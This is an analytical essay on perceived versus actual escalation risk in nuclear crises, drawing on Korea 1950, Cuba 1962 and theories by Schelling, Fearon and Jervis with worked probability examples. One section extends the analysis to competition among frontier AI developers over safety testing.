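# Perceived and actual escalation risk in crises between states and between AI developers

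## What perceived and actual escalation risk mean

Escalation risk is the probability that a confrontation will grow into a disaster. Between nuclear-armed states, the disaster is nuclear war. Between companies that build the most capable AI models, it could be the loss of control over a powerful system that one of them rushed into use. The risk leaders perceive can differ greatly from the actual risk, and they can act only on what they perceive. Scholars of international politics have argued for decades about how much these perceptions explain and how much follows simply from what each side stands to gain or lose.

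### One choice in October 1950

On 15 October 1950 President Harry Truman met General Douglas MacArthur, the commander of the United Nations forces in Korea, on Wake Island. North Korea had invaded the South in June, but MacArthur's troops had since driven the invaders back and were advancing deep into the North. Truman could let them continue towards the Yalu River, the border with China, or stop them short of it. A memorandum of 9 October, the Truman Library's *Meeting with the President* (1950), lists Chinese interference among the matters he wanted to appraise with MacArthur. When Truman asked about the chances of Chinese interference, MacArthur replied, "Very little," according to the record by Bradley (1950), *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950*. MacArthur said China had 300,000 men in Manchuria but could get only 50,000 to 60,000 across the river,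 with no air force to protect them.

China then intervened in massive numbers and surprised American leaders (Rose 2001, *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*). Any account of what went wrong has to distinguish four things.

The *actual risk* was the probability that China would enter the war, given each side's real forces, procedures and intentions. Much of that risk depended on what Chinese leaders feared, so their beliefs were part of the situation Truman faced.

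The *perceived risk* was the probability in Truman's mind. The Wake Island record does not put a number on it, but his advisers thought intervention was unlikely. In an estimate reproduced by Teaching American History, CIA analysts wrote that full-scale intervention was possible but "not probable in 1950" unless Moscow decided on global war. Like MacArthur, they thought the best military moment for it had passed.

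Truman's government also had a *guess about the rival's estimate*, in this case about what Beijing believed American intentions were. Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would step in to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. Jervis's *War and Misperception* (1988) treats this as a typical error. MacArthur's answer at Wake Island dealt with troops, river crossings and aircraft, and did not mention Chinese fears. Beijing also misjudged what its rival believed. According to *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND Corporation study of escalation, it tried to signal that it would fight, but did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message.

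The last factor is the *incentives*, meaning what Truman would gain or lose by each course. MacArthur expected organised resistance to end by Thanksgiving and hoped to have the Eighth Army back in Japan by Christmas. Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, needed a division for Europe. The Secretary of the Army was worried about money. MacArthur said that a Korea with ten American-equipped divisions would deter the Chinese Communists from moving south. All of this favoured finishing the war quickly, whatever anyone thought about the odds of Chinese intervention.

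Some definitions of escalation risk include incentives. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines escalation risk as both the probability and the consequence of an enemy's stronger response (CNAS 2022). This definition suits a commander planning an operation. To explain a leader's choice, it is better to treat only the probability as risk and count the consequences among the incentives, because a leader who thinks war is unlikely and one who thinks it is bearable may do the same thing for different reasons.

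### Crisis, escalation and resolve

A crisis is a confrontation in which a state's top decision-makers see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a heightened chance of military hostilities. *Short-Fuse Crisis Checklist* (Stares and Ladnier, 2026) is a guide for American officials who may have only days or hours of warning. Because the definition depends on what leaders see, one government can be in a crisis while its opponent is not. In mid-October 1950, China's leaders were arguably in a crisis with the United States, while Truman's government was not, because it saw little chance of fighting China.

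Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* adds that the increase must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may not share them. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target purely because the weapon suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw its first use as a major escalation.

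The RAND study describes three ways conflicts escalate. In *deliberate* escalation, a leader knowingly crosses a threshold, as Germany did in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to cripple the British economy. In *inadvertent* escalation, one side acts intentionally but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. The study's main example is the advance that brought China into the Korean War. *Accidental* escalation starts with an event that nobody in command intended, such as when German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

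The London case also shows how the routes can combine, since an accident led to two decisions. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, argue more generally that leaders in nuclear crises may lose control of an incident and still choose how to respond. CNAS (2024) goes further and calls truly inadvertent wars rare, because few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. That is compatible with the RAND account, where "inadvertent" has a different meaning. Leaders on both sides authorised the moves that set American and Chinese troops fighting in Korea, but the Americans misjudged how Beijing would take theirs.

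Resolve is an actor's willingness to accept losses and risks rather than give way. Nobody can observe it directly, as the political scientist Joshua Kertzer stressed in a talk summarised in NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), so each side has to infer the other's breaking point from indirect signs. Threats depend on these inferences. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, divides the expected punishment that deters an opponent into how severe the opponent thinks the punishment would be and how likely the opponent thinks the threatener is to inflict it. A threat can fail because of either. He adds that statesmen tend to think their own intentions are obvious, so they seldom consider how their actions look to the adversary. Each side's guesses can also reinforce the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two perfectly rational players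 could reason their way into a likelier war, each fearing what the other feared.

### Safe or lucky

A crisis that ends peacefully may still have been dangerous. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States forced the Soviet Union to withdraw nuclear missiles from Cuba, ended without war. Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense at the time, attributed that to luck on both sides. Donald Rumsfeld, who later held the same office, said that resolve, not luck, had won the Cold War as a whole. *Luck in war* (Hatfield, 2013) sets the two remarks side by side. Acheson, who had been so sure about China in 1950, agreed with McNamara about Cuba. Nautilus, a science magazine, quotes him calling it "plain dumb luck".

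The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis does not show how likely war was. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss that has so far always landed on tails, meaning no war. A coin that teeters on its edge before landing on tails is evidence of much greater danger than one that drops flat, and Hellman argues that in 1962 the coin teetered. President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even, based on incomplete information. Officials who favoured invading Cuba did not know that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons for repelling an invasion, a fact that came out only in 1992.

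One peaceful outcome is weak evidence about how risky a crisis was. Suppose an observer thinks a crisis was equally likely to have carried a 1 percent or a one-in-three risk of war. If it ends in peace, the observer should shift only to about 60 to 40 in favour of the lower figure, because peace was more likely than war in either case. A war would be much stronger evidence, shifting the odds to about 33 to 1 in favour of the higher figure. China's intervention is therefore real evidence against the estimate of "very little", though not proof. As Jervis notes in *War and Misperception*, a judgment that something will happen nine times in ten may still have been sound if it fails to happen once.

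More cases would help, but nuclear crises are few. In airline safety, accidents and near misses (events that could have become catastrophes if one or a few more things had gone wrong) are frequent enough to study, and hardly anyone is trying to cause a crash. Bennett, in a companion chapter to Hellman's, writes that neither condition holds for nuclear weapons. Jervis doubts that researchers with access to all the records can always establish even a state's intentions. Researchers can therefore only estimate actual risk. Leaders who forget this may credit their own skill for surviving a crisis. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) warns that overconfidence in controllability, the degree to which leaders rather than accidents or subordinates determine how far a crisis goes, is itself dangerous.

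### When perception matters

Leaders often misjudge situations, and many of their errors make no difference. Perception has an independent effect only if leaders facing the same stakes and forces would have chosen differently had they perceived them differently.

A simple model makes the test exact. Suppose that a leader would gain G by pressing on successfully instead of backing down, and would lose L if pressing on ended in catastrophe. If the leader weighs outcomes by their probabilities, and p is the perceived probability of catastrophe, pressing on looks better when

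(1 − p) × G > p × L, that is, when p < G / (G + L).

A leader's incentives set the risk threshold for retreating, which is 1 percent when the loss would be 99 times as large as the gain. A leader who believes the risk is 0.1 percent when it is really 0.5 percent is wrong by a factor of five but makes the same choice as a well-informed leader, because both figures are below the threshold. A leader who believes the risk is 0.5 percent when it is really 5 percent presses on when a well-informed leader would retreat.

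Jervis applies the counterfactual test to both world wars. In the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight, and the appeasers had misread Hitler completely. Yet Jervis concludes that war would have come anyway, since both sides preferred fighting to making the concessions that peace required. Had Britain and France understood Hitler, though, they would have fought much earlier and on better terms. In 1914, by Jervis's reading, Germany would probably have gone to war even if it had known that Britain would join France and Russia. But the leaders would probably have held back if they had foreseen four years of slaughter. On this view, their crucial mistake was about what the war would be like, not about each other's intentions.

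Korea is harder to judge. Had Truman thought Chinese intervention likely, he might have stopped the advance. But MacArthur had also told him that Chinese troops who tried to reach Pyongyang would meet "the greatest slaughter". If Truman believed that, he could have expected China to intervene and still continued the advance. He may have needed better beliefs about how damaging Chinese intervention would be, as well as how likely it was. A different choice at Wake Island would not necessarily have kept China out, either. *Dangerous Thresholds* cites work by the political scientist Thomas Christensen on Chinese records, which suggests that Beijing's real threshold was the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas, which MacArthur's forces had already crossed. But the test concerns only whether a belief changed the choice, not whether the choice changed the outcome.

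Leaders' beliefs may themselves result from their incentives. Jervis observes that leaders who see no tolerable diplomatic way out may exaggerate their chances of military victory to convince themselves that a solution exists, and that some form their views to fit what they have already done. In such cases, the beliefs recorded in the archives will match the leaders' choices perfectly, even though the beliefs had little independent effect on those choices. Researchers therefore need to ask how often leaders with the same stakes and forces, but different beliefs about the danger, would have acted differently.

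### From states to AI companies

The same question applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A chief executive who hears that a rival is close to a much stronger model might have to decide whether to cut short the safety testing of the company's own model. The situation involves the actual risk that the hurried model does great harm, the company's estimate of that risk, its guess about how the rival sees the race, and incentives. Escalation here means a move that raises the pace or the risks of the competition. It can be inadvertent. For example, a company might announce a result to attract staff, and a competitor might take the announcement as the start of a sprint.

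Crises between AI developers share three features with crises between states. Rivals are unsure of each other's progress, because outsiders cannot see models in training. They feel pressed for time. And one developer's haste could, at worst, harm its competitors and everyone else, much as one state's recklessness can in a nuclear crisis.

Competition between AI developers differs greatly from a crisis between states, though. Companies have no armies, and launching a product first may win customers but does not disarm the rival. They therefore have no equivalent of a first-use incentive, which is the advantage of using nuclear weapons before the adversary does. Companies compete for commercial gains that can often be divided, and the company in second place may still earn a lot, whereas a state that loses a war may lose its independence. A company can also buy access to a competitor's released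 model and test it, but a state cannot do this with an enemy's war plan. Finally, companies in the same country answer to a government that can make rules for all of them, while states have no such authority above them.

Crises between states and competition between AI developers also differ in how much time they leave for decisions. *Dangerous Thresholds* leaves arms races out of its analysis because they usually last so long that states have ample time to make deliberate, centralised decisions, although it accepts that some of the same dynamics apply. In this respect, competition between AI developers is more like an arms race than like the thirteen-day Cuban Missile Crisis. An executive who feels that there is no time to check a rumour about a rival may be facing a deadline that the company set for itself.

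These differences make the counterfactual test harder to apply to companies. The test should compare the company with how it would have acted if it had the same model and the same customers waiting, but believed its rival was a year further behind. If it would have released the model on the same day, fear of the rival did not affect the release date. Revenue and fear usually both push companies towards speed, so a fast release is poor evidence of either. Better evidence comes from whether a company changed its plans after learning that it had misjudged a rival, while its commercial position stayed the same.

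## How theories connect risk, belief and incentive

A threat to deliberately attack a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite the destruction of both countries. Yet nuclear-armed states have used the fear of war to press their claims over Berlin, Cuba and Taiwan. Theories of nuclear crises start from this puzzle, and they have traced the fear to accidents, misjudgments of rivals, anger and panic, and cold calculation. A leader's beliefs matter more in some of these theories than in others.

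### Risk as a bargaining tool

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known account of how leaders can use the risk of nuclear war when they cannot credibly threaten to start one. They can do things that might start a war by accident. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and it is the mechanism behind brinkmanship. In his analogy, which Pauly and McDermott take as their starting point, two mountaineers are chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But either can step closer to the edge or dance on the loose gravel, and the climber who minds the danger more will give way first. Schelling's purest real example was a fighter pilot "buzzing" another aircraft. The pilot does not want a collision, but both crews know that one could happen.

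Suppose that a leader facing such a threat values prevailing in a dispute at 10, yielding at 0 and war at minus 1,000. If the leader holds firm, either the rival gives way or war breaks out. Weighing these outcomes by their probabilities, the leader should hold firm only when the chance of war is below G / (G + L), where G is the gain from prevailing and L is the loss from war. Here that threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. If prevailing is worth 30, it rises to 30/1,030, or about 2.9 percent.

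| Value of prevailing | Chance of war | Expected value of holding firm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | +4.95 | Hold firm |
| 10 | 2% | −10.2 | Yield |
| 30 | 0.5% | +24.85 | Hold firm |
| 30 | 2% | +9.4 | Hold firm |

A leader who values prevailing at 10 and disaster at −1,000 would yield if they knew that the true risk of disaster was 2 percent. The same leader would hold firm if they mistakenly believed the risk was 0.5 percent, or if prevailing were worth 30 to them. In the first case, the leader accepts a gamble worth −10.2 while believing it is worth +4.95. In the second, the leader makes no mistake. An observer who sees only that the leader held firm cannot tell which case it was. Models of technology races have much the same structure, but the risky move is skipping a safety test rather than escalating a crisis.

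Brinkmanship aims to push the shared risk above the rival's threshold. Suppose prevailing is worth only 5 to the rival, so the rival's threshold is about 0.5 percent. If the first leader raises the shared risk to 0.7 percent, the gamble is still worthwhile for that leader but no longer for the rival, who should back down. This is what theorists mean when they say the balance of resolve decides nuclear crises. But the rival has to recognize the danger. If the rival estimates the risk at 0.3 percent, both sides hold firm, and the first leader has raised the actual risk without gaining anything.

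In a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, the political scientist Marika Landau-Wells stresses that a coercer's leverage depends on the target's beliefs (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023, published under the same title). A coercer may have many reasons why it might actually launch, but they give it no leverage unless the target can imagine them too.

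The risk of war also accumulates over a long crisis, which Schelling compared to repeated rounds of Russian roulette. If each day carries a 0.5 percent chance of war, the total chance is 0.9975 percent over two days, just above the threshold for a prize of 10, and about 6.3 percent over thirteen days. A leader who expects every day that the rival will back down the next can run a total risk that the leader would have refused at the start.

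Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 is the standard illustration. It raised the possibility that somebody would open fire, and Khrushchev, by this account, proved less willing to bear the risk. But much of the danger that week came from events Kennedy did not intend. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Researchers also need to measure resolve before the outcome. If they infer it from which side gave way, the theory will fit any crisis that ends with somebody backing down.

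### Bargaining between calculating leaders

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders who can do these sums sometimes fail to settle. War is costly, so there should usually be some bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. State A would win a war with a probability of 60 percent, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 50 from war and B can expect 30, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. Now suppose A overestimates its chance of winning at 85 percent. It expects 75 from war, but B will offer at most 70, so they fight.

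A may have good grounds for its confidence, such as a weapon that B has never seen. But telling B about it would not settle the matter, because a weaker A would make the same claim. B can learn much only from signals that a bluffer would be unwilling to send. Fearon's later work, which Pauly and McDermott count among the main theories of credible threats, distinguishes "tying hands" from "sinking costs". A leader ties hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, and sinks costs by paying for something up front, such as a deployment. In this kind of theory, mistaken beliefs can cause a war even when both leaders reason well from what they know.

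States can go to war without holding any mistaken belief. Jervis points out that a state may rationally fight despite poor odds if the concessions needed for peace would be almost as bad as defeat. If conceding is worth −80, losing a war −100 and winning one +50, fighting is the better choice whenever the chance of victory exceeds about 13 percent. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although the emperor's most trusted advisers had no confidence in the outcome. The army put its chances at fifty-fifty, and the navy expected to lose half its forces. In 1941 Japan's leaders overestimated their chances against the United States, but Jervis thinks they would have attacked even without that error, because they regarded giving up China as equivalent to giving up national survival.

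Nuclear weapons greatly increase the harm a war would do. If that harm is 1,000 for each side instead of 10, even leaders who are both certain of winning would do better to accept any division of the territory than to fight, so disagreement about who would win can no longer explain a deliberate war.

Pauly and McDermott recount that Robert Powell, who built formal models of nuclear bargaining, distinguished a "risk" model, in which escalation is uncontrolled, from a "punishment" model, in which leaders stay in control and inflict limited damage. Powell argued that once both sides have forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, rational leaders in control will keep limited strikes limited. In his view, the final step of escalation is irrational, so chance enters only through accidents or irrationality. His later models include an "autonomous" risk, which comes from being in a crisis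 at all and grows as the crisis goes on. Pauly and McDermott object that leaders also create risk on purpose.

Jervis reaches a similar point through the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. When any outcome, even surrender, is better than war, the most obvious danger is that each side wrongly expects the other to retreat. But as long as both sides control their own behaviour, this mistake leads to war only if someone has irrevocably committed to acting on it, because otherwise one side can still back down at the last minute. A leader who wants to look resolute may seek such a commitment, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

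### Spirals and failed deterrence

While the theories so far concern how far a rival will go, Jervis's best-known contribution concerns what the rival wants. In the *deterrence model*, the main danger is an aggressive state that underestimates others' willingness to fight, and concessions may encourage it. In the *spiral model*, two states that could settle their differences mistake each other for aggressors, and the threats each makes to keep the peace confirm the other's fears. Firmness prevents war in the first situation but helps cause it in the second. Jervis argues that disputes over the two models are mostly disagreements about a particular state's intentions.

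Firm threats can fail even against a state that believes them. Japan's leaders were sure that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, Jervis writes, but many expected a limited war followed by a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. When Hitler invaded Poland in September 1939, he foresaw war with Britain and France, but thought they would probably give up the fight after Poland's defeat. Both misjudged the size of the punishment, which the calculation above treats as fixed. In the 1960s American officials worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam credible, but the main problem was that the North valued reunification enough to fight the war they were threatening.

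In a spiral, by contrast, a state's defensive steps make it look hostile. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a neighbour is hostile, and then sees it mobilise its army. Suppose also that in such circumstances hostile states mobilise 90 percent of the time and defensive states 40 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such neighbours, 90 of the 100 hostile states and 360 of the 900 defensive states would mobilise. Only 90 of those 450 are hostile, so the observer's estimate should rise to 20 percent. If the observer wrongly assumes that only 5 percent of defensive states mobilise, it would expect just 45 of them to do so, and its estimate would jump to 90 out of 135, or 67 percent.

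The observer can make this error without prejudice about the neighbour's character, since the starting estimate of 10 percent is the same in both cases. The observer underestimates how frightened a peaceful state can be. Jervis thinks this mistake is common. Besides Acheson's confidence about China, his examples include a remark by Richard Perle, a former American assistant secretary of defense. Perle said that when in doubt about Soviet intentions, the United States should build up its arms, because if the Russians were aggressive it would need them, and if not it would only have wasted money. This leaves out the possibility that the build-up would frighten a peaceful Soviet Union into arming.

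The error also compounds. Suppose the alarmed observer mobilises in reply, and the neighbour interprets this using the same 5 percent assumption. Two defensive states are then each 67 percent sure that the other is hostile. If either sees a second step and weighs it the same way, its estimate rises to 97 percent. With the correct figures, two steps would give an estimate of 36 percent. Even that is too high, because a defensive state is more likely to take a second step once its neighbour has mobilised.

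A strong belief that a neighbour is hostile is most dangerous when there is a first-use incentive, so Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald sort nuclear crises into four types by that incentive and by controllability. Suppose war means a loss of 1,000 for the side struck first and 800 for the side that strikes, and that a hostile neighbour is certain to attack. Striking first is then the better choice only if the leader puts the chance of hostility above 80 percent. A leader whose estimate is 20, 36 or even 67 percent waits. A leader whose estimate is 97 percent strikes, even if the neighbour had no plan to attack. The two sides here go wrong because of a false assumption, whereas Schelling studied mutual fear between perfectly rational players.

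Growing hostility does not prove that misperception caused it. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s and ended in an American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis thinks this escalation mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, since Japan would risk defeat to dominate China and the United States would fight to prevent it. Historians are similarly divided over the Seven Years' War, which began in 1756. Patrice Higonnet argued that Britain and France had escalated a trivial dispute into a war that neither wanted. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America had been at stake from the start, and that the first moves were small only because each side expected an easy win.

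A crisis can also intensify itself through incentives alone. Retreating after a public confrontation harms a leader more, at home and abroad, than retreating at the beginning. In 1953 American intelligence analysts thought that the Communist powers would probably accept an armistice in Korea if they faced a clear choice in advance between concessions and severe military damage. The analysts warned that the choice would become much harder once the attacks had begun, because Communist prestige would then be involved. In the first calculation above, this corresponds to the prize growing from 10 to 30 during the crisis. A leader who judges the danger accurately throughout would yield to a 2 percent risk in the first week but hold firm against the same risk in the third.

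### Accidents, self-control and control of others

Schelling attributed the danger in a crisis to factors outside leaders' control. Pauly and McDermott seek to explain how a crisis can be frightening even though leaders still choose how to respond to a mishap, and they divide the risk into three sources.

*Accidents* include collisions, misaimed shots and mechanical failures. Leaders make them more likely by raising alert levels or sending forces close to the enemy, sometimes without realising how much danger this adds. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American fighters that took off to meet the stray U-2 carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures required it. Pauly and McDermott redraw Schelling's slope as a cliff with ledges. In their version, a climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps injured, and must still choose whether to climb back or jump.

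*Self-control* covers leaders who choose to escalate out of panic, rage or a false belief about what the enemy is doing. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more pessimistic and cautious. Neither side knows how the other's leader will react under pressure, so each has reason to worry even if both would prefer peace.

*Control of others* concerns decisions that the leader does not make. A government may have delegated the authority to fire, or a commander may ignore orders. In September 1944 the head of the Royal Air Force told Arthur Harris to concentrate his bombers on German oil and transport, but Harris kept bombing cities. Pauly and McDermott also put limited war under this heading. A leader can have perfect command of their own country's forces and still cross one of the enemy's red lines without knowing it, and the enemy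 then makes the next decision.

Their argument resembles one that the historian Marc Trachtenberg made about 1914, as Hymans and colleagues note. Trachtenberg found little basis for the view, held by many strategists, that the outbreak of the First World War proved events can run out of control. He argued that Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up the search for peace after weeks of strain and decided to let events take their course, which means he gave up control rather than lost it. Other scholars dispute that reading.

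Another calculation shows what Pauly and McDermott add to the older theory. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a serious incident, such as a downed aircraft, and, if one occurs, a 5 percent chance that some leader escalates to war. The total risk is 0.5 percent, and a leader with a prize of 10 should hold firm. If humiliated and exhausted leaders would escalate 20 percent of the time, the total risk is 2 percent and the same leader should yield. A government could know the reliability of every radar and aircraft and still get the total risk wrong by misjudging how leaders would react in that state.

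The reviewers accept that people matter, but doubt that Pauly and McDermott have explained how chance turns into leverage. Joshua Rovner draws on the same psychology to argue against them. Leaders tend to see a rival government as more united and competent than it is, so they are slow to believe that it might blunder into war. They may also see through a show of madness, as Richard Nixon's adversaries did when they took him for a cagey manipulator. If a leader did seem mad, nobody could trust him to stop once he had got what he wanted. Rovner adds that even otherwise aggressive leaders shrink from nuclear weapons. Leonid Brezhnev reportedly went pale when he saw estimates of what a nuclear war in Europe would do. Rovner therefore suggests that threats that leave something to chance may be poor tools of coercion, but not especially dangerous.

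Pauly and McDermott concede in their reply that the net effect of psychology on coercion is unclear. Rovner's main evidence on the danger is that no state has used nuclear weapons in eight decades of crises. Pauly and McDermott count about twenty nuclear crises. If each had carried a 2 percent risk of war, the chance of all twenty ending without one would be about two in three. At 0.5 percent, it would be about nine in ten. The record therefore fits Rovner's view somewhat better but is far from ruling out the other view.

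Landau-Wells objects to counting limited nuclear war as brinkmanship. If a state has already used a nuclear weapon, she argues, it evidently did not expect a devastating reply, so the threat meant to restrain it has failed. She also finds the analogy of mountaineers roped together unhelpful, because real climbers do not usually start out as enemies, and a psychological theory should explain the enmity.

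Janice Gross Stein asks for predictions. If Russian forces in Ukraine suddenly collapsed, she writes, its leaders might panic, which could push them to negotiate or to use an unconventional weapon to freeze the fighting. A slow war of attrition is less likely to cause panic because it gives leaders time to get used to losses. This is the most damaging of the objections, because a theory that links fear to both retreat and attack can fit any outcome. Pauly and McDermott agree that researchers need to establish which emotions lead to which actions, and they propose experiments to find out.

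### The rationalist reply

A rationalist can reply that perception and incentives are parts of the same explanation, because every expected-value calculation needs both probabilities and payoffs. A leader who holds firm because the risk looks like 0.5 percent is calculating just as much as one who holds firm because the prize is worth 30. Bargaining theorists already expect leaders to misjudge rivals who have reasons to hide what they know. The calculation can even include revenge, as a payoff to a leader who would enjoy it.

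Much of this reply is right. In the first example, neither the belief nor the prize determines the decision alone, so there is no point in asking which one really did. The counterfactual test still works because it changes one and holds the other fixed. But the reply proves less than it seems to, because a theorist with enough freedom to assign probabilities and payoffs after the fact can make almost any decision look sensible. The theory can explain decisions only if it includes a rule for how leaders form their beliefs. The usual rule is that they weigh the evidence correctly and do not let their wishes or fears interfere, but there are signs that leaders break it.

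One sign of faulty reasoning would be errors that mostly run in the same direction, because leaders who reason well from poor information should overestimate their rivals' hostility about as often as they underestimate it. Jervis judges that overestimates are more common. In 1973 Brezhnev told Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable. He may have thought he was giving the warning of war that the two countries had promised each other, but the Americans heard a threat. India understood China's fears in Korea in 1950, yet saw China's attack on India itself in 1962 as unprovoked.

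The evidence for a general bias is suggestive at best. As Jervis himself notes, historians study conflicts much more than peaceful relationships, so nobody knows how often governments misread each other without consequence. A rationalist could add that suspicion is prudent, since missing an attack is worse than preparing for one that never comes. But that difference in consequences can justify preparing without any increase in the estimated odds. A leader who sees a 20 percent chance of hostility has ample reason to prepare, and need not believe that the chance is 67 percent. Distinguishing caution from bias requires evidence of what leaders privately thought the odds were, or experiments in which the researcher sets the true odds.

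Emotion is also hard to include in the payoffs, because leaders may not know in advance how much they will want revenge. Stein argues, in Hymans and colleagues, that people sometimes discover their preferences only by acting, and she quotes Schelling's own remark that a government's response to a complex crisis may surprise the government itself. A leader who calmly accepts the risk of an incident is partly betting on how angry they will be after it. That anger would change both their estimate of the chance of victory and the value they place on fighting. The effect need not be destabilising. Landau-Wells cites earlier work in which McDermott and her colleagues argued that everyone expects a nuclear attack to provoke revenge, whatever the cost, and that this expectation helps to deter such an attack.

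Jervis, drawing on cognitive psychology, notes that people's images of other states change slowly and persist despite contrary information. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, saw threatening motives even in Khrushchev's arms cuts of the mid-1950s. That was not in itself irrational. If hostile states cut their arms as often as friendly ones do, whether to save money or to lull their enemies, a cut is no evidence of a state's intentions and the observer should ignore it.

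Whatever payoffs a theorist assumes, probability theory requires an observer's possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, to average to the original estimate. In the mobilisation example, seeing the neighbour mobilise should raise the estimate of hostility from 10 to 20 percent, so seeing it not mobilise should lower the estimate to about 1.8 percent. An observer who becomes more suspicious when a rival mobilises, but no less suspicious when it does not, is not following the evidence.

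Jervis describes leaders who come close to this pattern. Crises, occupations and new weapons attract attention, while cooperation often seems like a non-event. American statesmen drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War or its willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty in 1955. A leader who counts only the alarming events will eventually become convinced that a purely defensive rival is hostile if that rival occasionally mobilises.

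## What archives and testimony show about leaders' perceptions

Historians rely on secret recordings, minutes, intelligence estimates and participants' recollections to work out how likely leaders privately thought escalation was. They have studied the Cuban missile crisis more intensely than any other nuclear confrontation, yet they still disagree about what President Kennedy believed. They disagree partly about what the documents mean and partly about how to classify a crisis based on them.

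### Two variables and four types of crisis

Bell and Macdonald's framework, which sorts crises by first-use incentives and controllability, is the clearest attempt to combine the two kinds of evidence. They describe two sources of first-use incentives. If one side could destroy most of the other's arsenal in a surprise attack, the stronger side has a reason to strike, and the weaker side has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons. A state with a weaker army may also plan to use nuclear weapons against an invading force. Bell and Macdonald therefore look at how unequal the arsenals are, whether either side has such a plan, and whether leaders think first use would bring them political advantages.

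They judge controllability by four indicators: firm command over nuclear weapons, red lines that both sides understand, separation between conventional fighting and nuclear forces, and reliable communication. The two variables produce four types of crisis.

| Type | First-use incentive | Controllability | Main nuclear danger | What tends to decide the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
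| Stability-instability | Low | High | Very little | Conventional forces | Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | High | High | A deliberate decision | Conventional forces, then nuclear forces if the crisis nears nuclear use | Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Low | Low | Loss of control | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | High | Low | Both | Nuclear forces | A possible US–North Korean crisis |

At Doklam, Indian and Chinese troops faced each other on a disputed Himalayan plateau, but neither government seriously feared nuclear war. "Stability-instability" is the idea that a stable nuclear stalemate makes smaller clashes seem safe. In a staircase crisis, leaders escalate deliberately, one step at a time, and could choose to go as far as using nuclear weapons.

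In Bell and Macdonald's framework, leaders' perceptions affect the coding of first-use incentives much more than the coding of controllability. An incentive counts only if it exists and a leader sees it. They code controllability mainly from how forces, procedures and communications really were, so a danger that neither leader knew about still counts. This makes sense because a leader has to notice an advantage to be tempted by it, but a weapon can go off without anyone having noticed the danger. However, the rule for incentives misses a leader who has no real incentive but might strike first because they wrongly believe it would succeed. Bell and Macdonald accept that the framework needs to take more account of misperception.

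### Did Kennedy see an advantage in striking first?

Bell and Macdonald classify the Cuban missile crisis as a brinkmanship crisis because they find that neither side had a meaningful incentive to use nuclear weapons first. In *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019), Brendan Green and Austin Long criticise this judgment, and Bell and Macdonald defend it. If Green and Long are right, the crisis should be classified as a firestorm, the most dangerous type.

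Both sides agree that the United States had far more nuclear weapons. By Bell and Macdonald's count, it could have launched 1,000 to 2,000 warheads at the Soviet Union, most of them carried by more than 500 bombers and 200 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had about 160 long-range bombers, 38 intercontinental missiles and 48 submarines with nuclear missiles. The two sides disagree about how much of the Soviet force would have survived a surprise attack, and whether Kennedy thought he had a usable advantage.

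Bell and Macdonald point out that the United States did not know where all the Soviet warheads were, and that officials worried about the accuracy of American missiles. Green and Long answer that a first strike would have relied on bombers. Carl Kaysen of the National Security Council staff and Harry Rowen of the Pentagon sketched such an attack during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to leave the city. Bombers would have been accurate enough to destroy Soviet nuclear forces, which had no hardened shelters, and could have flown low to avoid Soviet air defences. American intelligence had also located the Soviet missiles and bombers, though not every warhead. Kaysen later said, "We had a highly confident first strike." He recalled that the Soviets had only six or seven operational missiles, plus three or four at test sites, and that their bombers were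 on low alert.

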